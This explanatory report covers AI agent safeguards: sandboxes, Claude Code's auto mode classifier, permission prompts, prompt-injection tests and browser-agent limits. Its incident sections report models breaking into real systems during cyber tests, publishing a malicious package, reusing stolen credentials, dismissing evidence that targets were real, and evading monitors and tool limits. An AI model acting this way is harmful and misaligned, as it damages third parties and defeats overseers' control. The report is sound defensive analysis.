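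OpenAI's assurance about autonomous weapons rests partly on existing law and Pentagon policy. Where its prohibitions only restate current rules, the government could loosen them by changing those rules. Anthropic objected that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, a problem that a promise to obey the law doesn't solve. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, and neither company has shown outsiders how well the checks work on a classified network.

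The Pentagon also wanted a more compliant model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew this a few hours later. Biddle had requested only final documents, and none of those released was marked as a draft. Whichever account is right, the request targeted the refusals trained into the model, which would remain even if a developer lost all its other controls.

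Less is public about the other companies' terms. The May announcement refers only to "lawful operational use", which resembles the wording Anthropic rejected.

OpenAI's arrangement is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's reasoning. OpenAI runs its own safety checks on a military network, so it can interfere with the model's work more directly than Anthropic could. If a supplier is risky because it can stop its product from working, OpenAI is the riskier supplier. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement, which suggests that it objected to Anthropic more because of the contract than because of technical control.

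### Replacing Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, shortly after that deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Commercial customers had lost Fable in an evening, but the government controlled the servers on the classified networks, so it could keep Claude running while it arranged replacements.

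Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. Having several suppliers also weakens any one company's conditions, because the Pentagon can move the work to a company with looser terms. Anthropic's two prohibitions therefore restricted only the military's use of Claude. An open-weight model would give the Pentagon still more freedom, because its engineers could run the model on an air-gapped network and train away its refusals without asking the developer.

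## Sandboxes for code-running agents

A sandbox isolates only the commands that one agent runs, rather than a whole network as an air gap does. The operating system enforces the sandbox's restrictions, so they still apply even if a prompt injection takes over the model.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the two parts of Claude Code's sandbox for the user's own computer. With file isolation, a command can by default change files only in the project folder where the agent is working, but it can read nearly everything else on the computer. Network isolation limits the addresses a command can contact by sending its traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against an approved list. The same restrictions apply to any program the command starts.

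File isolation and network isolation are each weak without the other. If an attacker takes over an agent that has file isolation but an open network, the agent can read the programmer's SSH keys (files that log their owner in to other computers) and send them to the attacker. If the agent has network isolation but no file isolation, it can't contact the attacker directly, but it can alter a start-up script that another program will later run outside the sandbox, where the approved list doesn't apply.

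Claude Code's default settings let the agent read so many files that the approved list is the main protection for secrets. A cautious user can also block the agent from reading the home folder, except for the current project.

### A harmless task, check by check

Suppose a programmer turns on the sandbox and tells Claude Code to add a date-handling package (ready-made code from a public registry) to a JavaScript project, then run the tests. The model outputs a request to run npm, the standard installer. Claude Code checks the request against the user's permission rules and finds nothing that forbids it. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, Claude Code then runs the command without asking the user for approval.

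The installer, npm, tries to contact the registry. If the registry isn't on the approved list, the proxy holds the connection and the programmer can refuse it, allow it once or allow it permanently. Once the programmer agrees, npm downloads the package and saves it in the project folder, which file isolation permits. If npm tries to write to another folder, the operating system blocks it unless the programmer has added that folder to the settings.

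Some packages run a script during installation that the programmer has usually never read. The script runs under the same limits as npm, so a malicious one could read many of the programmer's files but send them only to approved addresses. It could still damage the project, because the agent needs permission to write there.

The tests may then fail if Jest, a popular program for running JavaScript tests, uses a file-watching tool called Watchman, which doesn't work inside the sandbox. Claude can read the error and run the tests again with Watchman turned off. It can also ask to run the command outside the sandbox. If the programmer approves the permission prompt, that command runs without either kind of isolation. An administrator can disable this option, though some tools, such as Docker, only work outside the sandbox.

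The approved list also doesn't block harmful uses of the sites on it. Claude Code's standard proxy checks a site's name but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that approving a site as broad as github.com can allow stolen data to be sent out through it.

### Defaults, and whose machine runs the code

Claude Code's local sandbox was off by default in May 2026, and users turned it on with a command. If a required component was missing, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox. A company could make the sandbox compulsory for its employees and lock the list of addresses. The list of writable folders was harder to lock, because Claude Code added the employee's own entries to the company's.

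The local sandbox covers only terminal commands and the programs they start. Claude's file-editing tools follow the permission rules instead, and when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop.

The web version of Claude Code runs every session in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the user's real credential for code repositories stays outside the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential, and a proxy checks each action, for example that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch, before adding the real one. A hijacked agent can't leak the real credential because it never has it, so this protects the credential better than an approved list does.

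OpenAI's 2025 documentation described stricter defaults for Codex. The local version normally started with its sandbox on and network access off. The cloud version ran in OpenAI's containers and had no internet access while the agent worked unless the user enabled it.

ChatGPT's agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, used a remote browser and a terminal. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the terminal could send only GET requests, and only to download images or certain datasets. The 2023 browser plugin was also limited to GET requests. The limit on what the terminal could download matters because the address in a GET request can carry stolen data. The browser had much wider access to the web, so the terminal's limits covered only part of what the agent could do.

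| Product | Where commands run | Default | What the user can widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local (May 2026) | The user's computer | Sandbox off | Folders, addresses, and which commands run outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code, web (October 2025) | Anthropic's servers | Sandbox on | The addresses it can reach |
| Codex, local (2025) | The user's computer | Sandbox on, network off | Folders and network access; the user can also turn the sandbox off |
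| Codex, cloud (2025) | OpenAI's servers | Sandbox on, no internet while the agent works | Internet access, in full or for chosen addresses |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI's servers | Terminal limited to a few kinds of download | The data it can see, by connecting accounts such as Google Drive |

A sandbox can also make an agent less annoying to use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because Claude no longer had to ask before each command that stayed inside the sandbox's limits. Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without reading. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox would stop. People whose work depends on Docker or unusual network addresses would probably see a smaller reduction.

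A sandbox is still useful with an open-weight model, because the operating system applies the same restrictions whichever model issues a command. Anthropic has published its sandbox software as open source, so developers can add it to frameworks that lack a sandbox. Some people still run agents on their main computers without one.

### Tests that reached real systems

Developers also use sandboxes for their own tests, often with the model's usual safeguards removed to measure its full abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during such tests. An outside partner had built all the exercises, in which the model had to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a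 configuration mistake had left the connection open.

The consequences were real but limited. One model attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the four.

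In these cases the test environment was set up incorrectly, so the models had no barrier to break. Checking the connection before each test could have revealed the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported another kind of incident in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no network barrier that could fail.

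In OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the sandbox itself failed. OpenAI had tested it and cut it off from the internet, but the agents could still reach an internal service for installing software packages, which had its own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the service.

The programmer in the earlier example makes a similar exception by approving a package registry. Agents that can't install software are much less useful, so most sandboxes need an exception like this, and each one adds software that an agent might be able to exploit.

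OpenAI also missed a chance to stop the attack. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was. They repaired the service and restarted the tests. Agents had regained internet access by 8 July, but a security alert didn't expose their activity until 19 July.

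Anthropic's August review suggests that configuration mistakes are more common than sandbox escapes. Its monitors examined recent internal tests of unreleased models and found none that had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox. They found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. The monitors could have failed to recognise an escape.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further, milder cases on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. These cases had little to do with sandboxes. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, ran commands on a server with a basic software flaw, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

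Only the last of these involved a limit on Claude's own tools. A list of approved websites could have kept Claude off the other sites, but it can't block only the forms that the agent shouldn't submit on an approved site.

### What a weakened sandbox measures

A mistake in setting up a sandbox does no harm if the model doesn't exploit it, so developers also need to know how a model behaves when it finds one. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the instructions had misled the models. It revised that view in September, after finding that the models were reckless in pursuing the task and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real.

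The findings were worst for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted its run from various points and edited the text to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. The misleading instructions still matter, because a model free to believe the evidence might have stopped earlier, but they don't fully explain this result.

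Anthropic has another test in which it deliberately weakens the sandbox and counts how often the model uses credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) gives the results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
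| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from Mythos 5 is large, but the difference between the two newer models is probably too small to mean much. Anthropic deliberately made the sandbox easy to leave, so the test measures the models' conduct rather than how well the sandbox contains them. The 3.1% rate means that Mythos 5.2 usually didn't use the opening. A less restrained model in the same sandbox could have a far higher rate, as Mythos 5 did.

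A model's behavior also depends on its circumstances. In an OpenAI test of how often a model compromises the systems around it, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, which makes it hard to know what they would do on a real network. Mythos 5.2 states more often than other recent Claude models that it may be in a test.

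Developers run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times, so even a low rate adds up. If 10,000 runs all offered the same opening, a model that took it 3.1% of the time would do so in about 310 runs. A properly sealed sandbox would protect outsiders even in those runs.

### Changes after the incidents

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests after discovering the incidents, then restarted them with more layers of protection. A new classifier checks for attempts to leave the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and had its own models look for ways out.

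Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to similar practices. By default, their sandboxes should connect only to the model's API, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than claim that it has no access, because if that claim is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as fake.

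Testers should also confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents that get stuck on one look for other ways to complete it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones its agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls so that compromising one service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI had such monitors before July but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before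 the agents breached Hugging Face.

Anthropic's results with monitors were more mixed. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the company's own incidents. But a separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A record of the addresses the model had contacted would have been harder to dismiss.

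*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. This protects website owners without relying on the model's judgement, provided the connection really is closed. It also makes the tests less realistic, because customers' agents still use the live web.

Those customers' models have safeguards that were removed for the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI expects that open-source models will soon be about as capable as its own. If such a model runs without a provider's safeguards, a mistake in setting up the sandbox could leave nothing to stop the agent.

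## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the automated check that replaced them

A permission prompt can stop a command from running, unlike a sandbox, which limits what the command can reach once it runs. By default, Claude Code originally required the user's approval for every terminal command and file change.

A programmer who wanted a failing test fixed might therefore approve the first test run, then the edit, then the second test run. They could tell Claude Code to stop asking about a particular kind of command, or start it with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which turned off nearly all the prompts. Anthropic advised using this *bypass mode* only in an isolated environment, where a mistake could do little damage.

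In 2026 Anthropic added *auto mode*, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Within about six months it was the default in Claude Code for nearly everyone.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the new mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team plans, and presented it as a middle path between constant prompts and none. The mode reached the Pro plan in May and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June, where customers had to opt in. On 10 July it opened to all Claude Code users. At about the same time, Anthropic renamed the mode that asks for permission first from "default" to "Manual".

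Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change on 7 August. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

That exception lasted about six weeks. On 28 September Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan and through every cloud provider. Administrators can choose a different default or disable auto mode. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in Manual mode unless someone changes the setting.

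On 22 October, after the change to Claude Code, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for them. Anthropic's *Release notes* up to 12 November mention neither the October change nor one for Enterprise customers, so they don't show whether the Enterprise change has happened.

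### What the classifier checks

Most actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's or their company's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then lets Claude read files and edit most files in the project without review, since a programmer can usually undo an edit. Most of what remains goes to the classifier, including terminal commands that change something and requests to outside services.

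Auto mode also suspends any of the user's own rules that would let the most dangerous commands skip the review. For example, a user tired of prompts may have allowed every command that starts with "python", but a Python program can do almost anything. Claude Code restores these rules when the user leaves auto mode.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the actions Claude wants to take. It doesn't read Claude's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the files and web pages Claude has read, which might contain a prompt injection. If a web page tells Claude to send the user's passwords to a strange address, the classifier doesn't read the page, but it can block the resulting command because the user never mentioned that address. A separate check scans incoming content for injections and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

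Many of the actions Anthropic worries about involve no attacker. In one internal case, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version that launched in March, which worked in two stages. The first made a quick yes-or-no decision and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second reasoned about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%.

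The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and the full system missed 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to a force push, which can overwrite other people's work. The 17% figure is imprecise because the sample is small.

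When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and normally looks for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A wrongly blocked action therefore often means only that Claude has to try again, and the user may never notice.

### Which questions people read

Anthropic's main argument for the change is approval fatigue. In its August announcement, the company reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The March figure was 93%, but the two figures may cover different users, so they don't establish a trend.

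Many people avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed anything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python.

Claude can research a task and propose a plan before it changes anything. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

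A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, before the work starts. Permission requests can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often while the user is doing something else, and each may concern a command that takes effort to understand. People seem to read questions about what they want done more carefully than questions about whether a command is safe.

But the two rejection rates measure attention only imperfectly. A user can reject a plan because it misses a requirement or because they don't like it, and Claude will then revise it. Most commands deserve approval, and if 98% were harmless and useful, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 98%. Measuring attention requires showing people prompts they should refuse.

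### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also measured how auto mode handled the same commands.

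The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. It follows that the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
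|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Claude Code had required approval from both the tester and the classifier, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only six more than the classifier stopped alone, and requiring both would have brought back all the interruptions.

The testers were worse than usual at catching commands that the classifier missed, which is where a second reviewer is most useful. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only six (5.2%) of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Perhaps the missed commands looked less dangerous to both.

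The testers' refusal rate also dropped over a session, from about 17% for dangerous commands that came early to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but part of the drop could arise because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late.

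#### How far the result extends

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so none of their own code was at risk. A programmer whose company could lose its database would probably read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

The basic result is fairly robust because the gap is so large. Programmers who caught dangerous commands at four times the rate of these testers would still catch only about 54% of them. The ordinary user would beat the classifier on commands like these only if the study were badly unrepresentative.

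But it tested only the case where someone had inserted a clearly dangerous command. An agent's real mistakes often look like sensible next steps, and what matters may be whether the user wanted that step. A person who knows the project has an advantage there, because the classifier's only input is what the user has typed and what Claude has done. The 52 real cases are closer to this situation, but Anthropic didn't compare the classifier with people on them.

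The study also doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would have stopped a harmless command. Anthropic commissioned it, published the results and sells the product, although an outside vendor ran the sessions.

The average tester is a low standard for judging auto mode. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

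### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a company's live database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%.

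These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Nothing suggests the real flagging rates were like this, but the published figures are consistent with it.

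The people in the two groups also differed. Auto mode was optional in May and June, and those who chose it may have been more experienced or may have given Claude different work. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study but adds little to it.

### Attacks on auto mode and on Codex's automatic review

Attackers, unlike users and agents who make innocent mistakes, look for whatever the classifier misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. In April 2026, outside researchers published a separate stress test that found gaps in auto mode, then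 still a research preview.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare how the two products handle prompt injections. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, in which a successful attack could steal data or commit fraud.

| Product and model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
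| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Claude did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test hardly measured how much auto mode helps. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack in bypass mode, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing left to block. OpenAI's auto-review had more to block and clearly helped, cutting successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 in 720 attempts to 42.

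The comparison with Codex also needs some caution. Anthropic paid for it, and Trajectory Labs connected both products to the same simple browser tools, leaving out the protections built into each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. But the attacks don't seem to have been chosen to favour Claude, since Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older Claude model.

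OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic at least once. Hall, an editor at the technology site 9to5Mac, noted that OpenAI had temporarily opted out of automatic approval for its most powerful version of GPT-5.6.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that automatic review is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he pointed out that the classifier had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the controlled study, and he wanted more independent evidence on prompt injection. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a malicious program that steals the user's data.

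This would be a difficult case for the classifier, because the command resembles ordinary preparation for a test and the classifier doesn't read the instructions that prompted it. A person asked to approve the command would find it just as difficult. Willison would rather keep data and tools that could cause harm away from the agent, which a well-configured sandbox can partly do.

### What still stops for a person

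Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks the user in some situations:

- when a rule written by the user or their company requires a prompt
- the first time Claude uses its file tools to read something outside the project
- before a command that it recognises as deleting an especially important folder, such as the user's home folder
- when a tool requires the user's approval, or the company has set one of its connected services to ask
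- after the classifier has blocked too many actions

If nobody answers the deletion prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and Claude carries on with other work. Anthropic added this time limit in September. It suits people who leave an agent running overnight.

By default, the classifier blocks many other risky actions without prompting the user, such as releasing software to customers, deleting large amounts of cloud data or merging code that no person has approved. The user can often lift a block by telling Claude specifically what it may do. To allow a force-push, for example, the user must name the branch, the line of development that the push would overwrite. This takes more thought than clicking "approve", so it may avoid some of the problem with the old prompts.

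Some blocks apply even when the user asks for the action. For example, the classifier should never approve sending the user's secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Users can also add limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to push code until they have reviewed it. The classifier then blocks pushes that it would normally allow. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must not happen, because rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, including bypass mode.

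### Who controls the check now

Anthropic's classifier now makes most of the decisions that users used to make, but users can still choose whether to use it. In the terminal, pressing Shift+Tab switches a session from auto mode back to manual approval. Bypass mode is also still available to users who enable it when they start Claude Code.

The new default mainly affects people who were still getting permission prompts. Users who had already made bypass mode their default keep it, though Claude Code may show them a one-time offer to switch. Some companies have used auto mode to move people out of bypass mode. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

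Anthropic has also loosened bypass mode, in which Claude Code normally still asks before deleting an important folder. A recent version lets users turn off that prompt with a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic intends the setting only for isolated environments whose contents the user can do without.

Company administrators can disable bypass mode, auto mode or both for employees. In June, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced that administrators could also stop employees from automatically skipping prompts in Copilot, a competing coding assistant.

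In many sessions, the classifier now runs on Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code blocks an action if the server doesn't return a decision. The check is still a user-side limit, because the user can leave auto mode or send requests to Claude from another framework that doesn't use the classifier.

The automated check is probably stronger than manual prompts were for users who approved almost everything. The default is now weaker for the minority who read each prompt, although they can go back to manual approval. When a person approves a bad command, the mistake usually affects one session. A trick that gets past the shared classifier could work against many users until Anthropic fixes it, though one fix would then protect most of them.

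Auto mode gives third parties some protection from an agent that oversteps, for example by blocking it from deleting a colleague's work on a shared system. Like the prompts it replaced, it does little to stop a user who intends harm, because that user can turn it off.

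## Blocked sites and forbidden tasks for browser agents

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms, often on sites where the user has already logged in. Claude Code's auto mode judges actions one at a time, but browser agents also have fixed limits on which sites they may open and which tasks they may do. Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened several of these limits since 2025, and their agents can now do some previously forbidden things if the user gives permission.

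### Claude in Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers an extension that lets Claude work in their Chrome browser. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced that Claude could not use financial, adult or pirated-content sites. The company was worried about prompt injection. In one test, before Anthropic added new defences, a fake security email asked for a mailbox to be cleaned up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. The same mistake on a bank's website could have cost the user money.

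By late November 2026, the Claude in Chrome extension was available on every paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude still could not open adult or pirated-content sites, but it could open financial sites with the user's permission. Earlier that month, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the sites blocked by default. Either Anthropic changed the rule in November or it hadn't updated the troubleshooting page. Anthropic still strongly advises against managing financial accounts through the extension, but users now make that decision and bear the risk.

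#### Forbidden tasks

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed things Claude must not do, whatever permissions the user has given:

- make purchases, financial transactions or trades
- create accounts
- handle sensitive credit card or identity data
- permanently delete emails, files or messages
- download files from untrusted sources
- modify system files
- give investment or financial advice
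- carry out instructions that come from emails or web pages

Three other actions always need the user's explicit permission: changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into a website.

The November safety page has a shorter list of forbidden tasks: making investment transactions, bypassing captchas (the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots), entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces. It doesn't mention buying things, creating accounts or deleting files. Anthropic may have kept those bans, because the page refers readers to the permissions guide for more detail.

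Anthropic's pages are also inconsistent about purchases. According to the pilot announcement and the extension's January 2026 Chrome Web Store listing, Claude asks before buying something, but the permissions guide prohibits purchases altogether. The safety page lists entering sensitive data both as forbidden and as an action that Claude must confirm first.

#### What enforces the limits

A site block is fairly easy to enforce, because software can compare an address with a list before the agent acts. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, when an employee types the address of a site their company has blocked into Claude Cowork's built-in browser, the page loads, but Claude's tools don't work on it. Hidden instructions can't override the list, though Anthropic admits that its own list probably misses some sites.

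A list of blocked addresses can't distinguish a purchase from any other click, so enforcing the limits on forbidden tasks requires some kind of judgement. The permissions guide doesn't explain what enforces them. In the default mode a classifier reviews each action, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a check that blocks actions that don't match the user's request. That check is useful against a hijacked agent, but less obviously so when the user has asked for the forbidden purchase.

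The extension also has a "Skip all approvals" mode, with no automatic checks on Claude's actions. According to the guide, the bans still apply in this mode. Unless the extension contains a check that Anthropic hasn't described, they depend on Claude's training and the standing instructions it receives before each task. Claude will probably follow the bans most of the time, but they are a much weaker barrier than the site filter.

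Passwords have better protection. A user can let the password manager 1Password fill in a login directly, so Claude never receives the password.

### OpenAI's agent and the Atlas browser

At launch, ChatGPT's agent had a "watch mode" that paused it on sensitive sites, such as the user's email or bank account, if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The user had to be present for the agent to continue, but the mode could not ensure that they were paying attention.

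OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse gambling and transfers between financial accounts. But in tests it refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers, compared with 98% for one version of its predecessor, Operator. Asking for confirmation was a better safeguard against mistakes, since the agent did so before every financial transaction in OpenAI's tests. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the MIT AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues, notes that the agent could sometimes carry on when it asked for feedback and got none.

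OpenAI built the agent into its browser, Atlas, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) said the agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach the computer's other apps and files. It also paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching. A logged-out mode kept it away from the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* still listed the same limits in June 2026.

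OpenAI discontinued both products by the end of the summer. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August as the day Atlas would stop working, and by September *ChatGPT agent* described the agent as no longer available. Their replacements have fewer fixed limits. According to *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT can now start downloads, though it may ask before saving a file.

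A second replacement, the cloud browser, runs on a remote computer and continues after the user has closed their own, nearly the opposite of watch mode. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the remaining controls. ChatGPT asks before opening each new website unless the user chooses a looser setting. Under any setting, it is supposed to ask before making a payment, confirming a booking or doing anything else hard to reverse. After a separate model checks a password request for signs of phishing, the user types the password into a form that the browsing model can't see.

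The page says ChatGPT may restrict some actions but doesn't mention bank transfers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still trains ChatGPT to refuse them.

### Google's auto browse

Google launched its browser agent, auto browse, on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Dsilva's *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (2026) announced its extension to paying Android users in the United States in August.

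Google prefers to hand sensitive steps back to the user. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives the examples of completing a financial transaction, accepting terms of service and creating an account. Gemini is also meant to ask before it sends a message, submits a form or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. Google doesn't promise that this will always work and warns that Gemini might buy something without permission.

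According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Chrome has a fixed rule for sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones. It checks addresses against a list of these sites and requires confirmation before the agent opens any of them. For purchases and messages, Chrome relies on the agent to try to recognise when it should stop.

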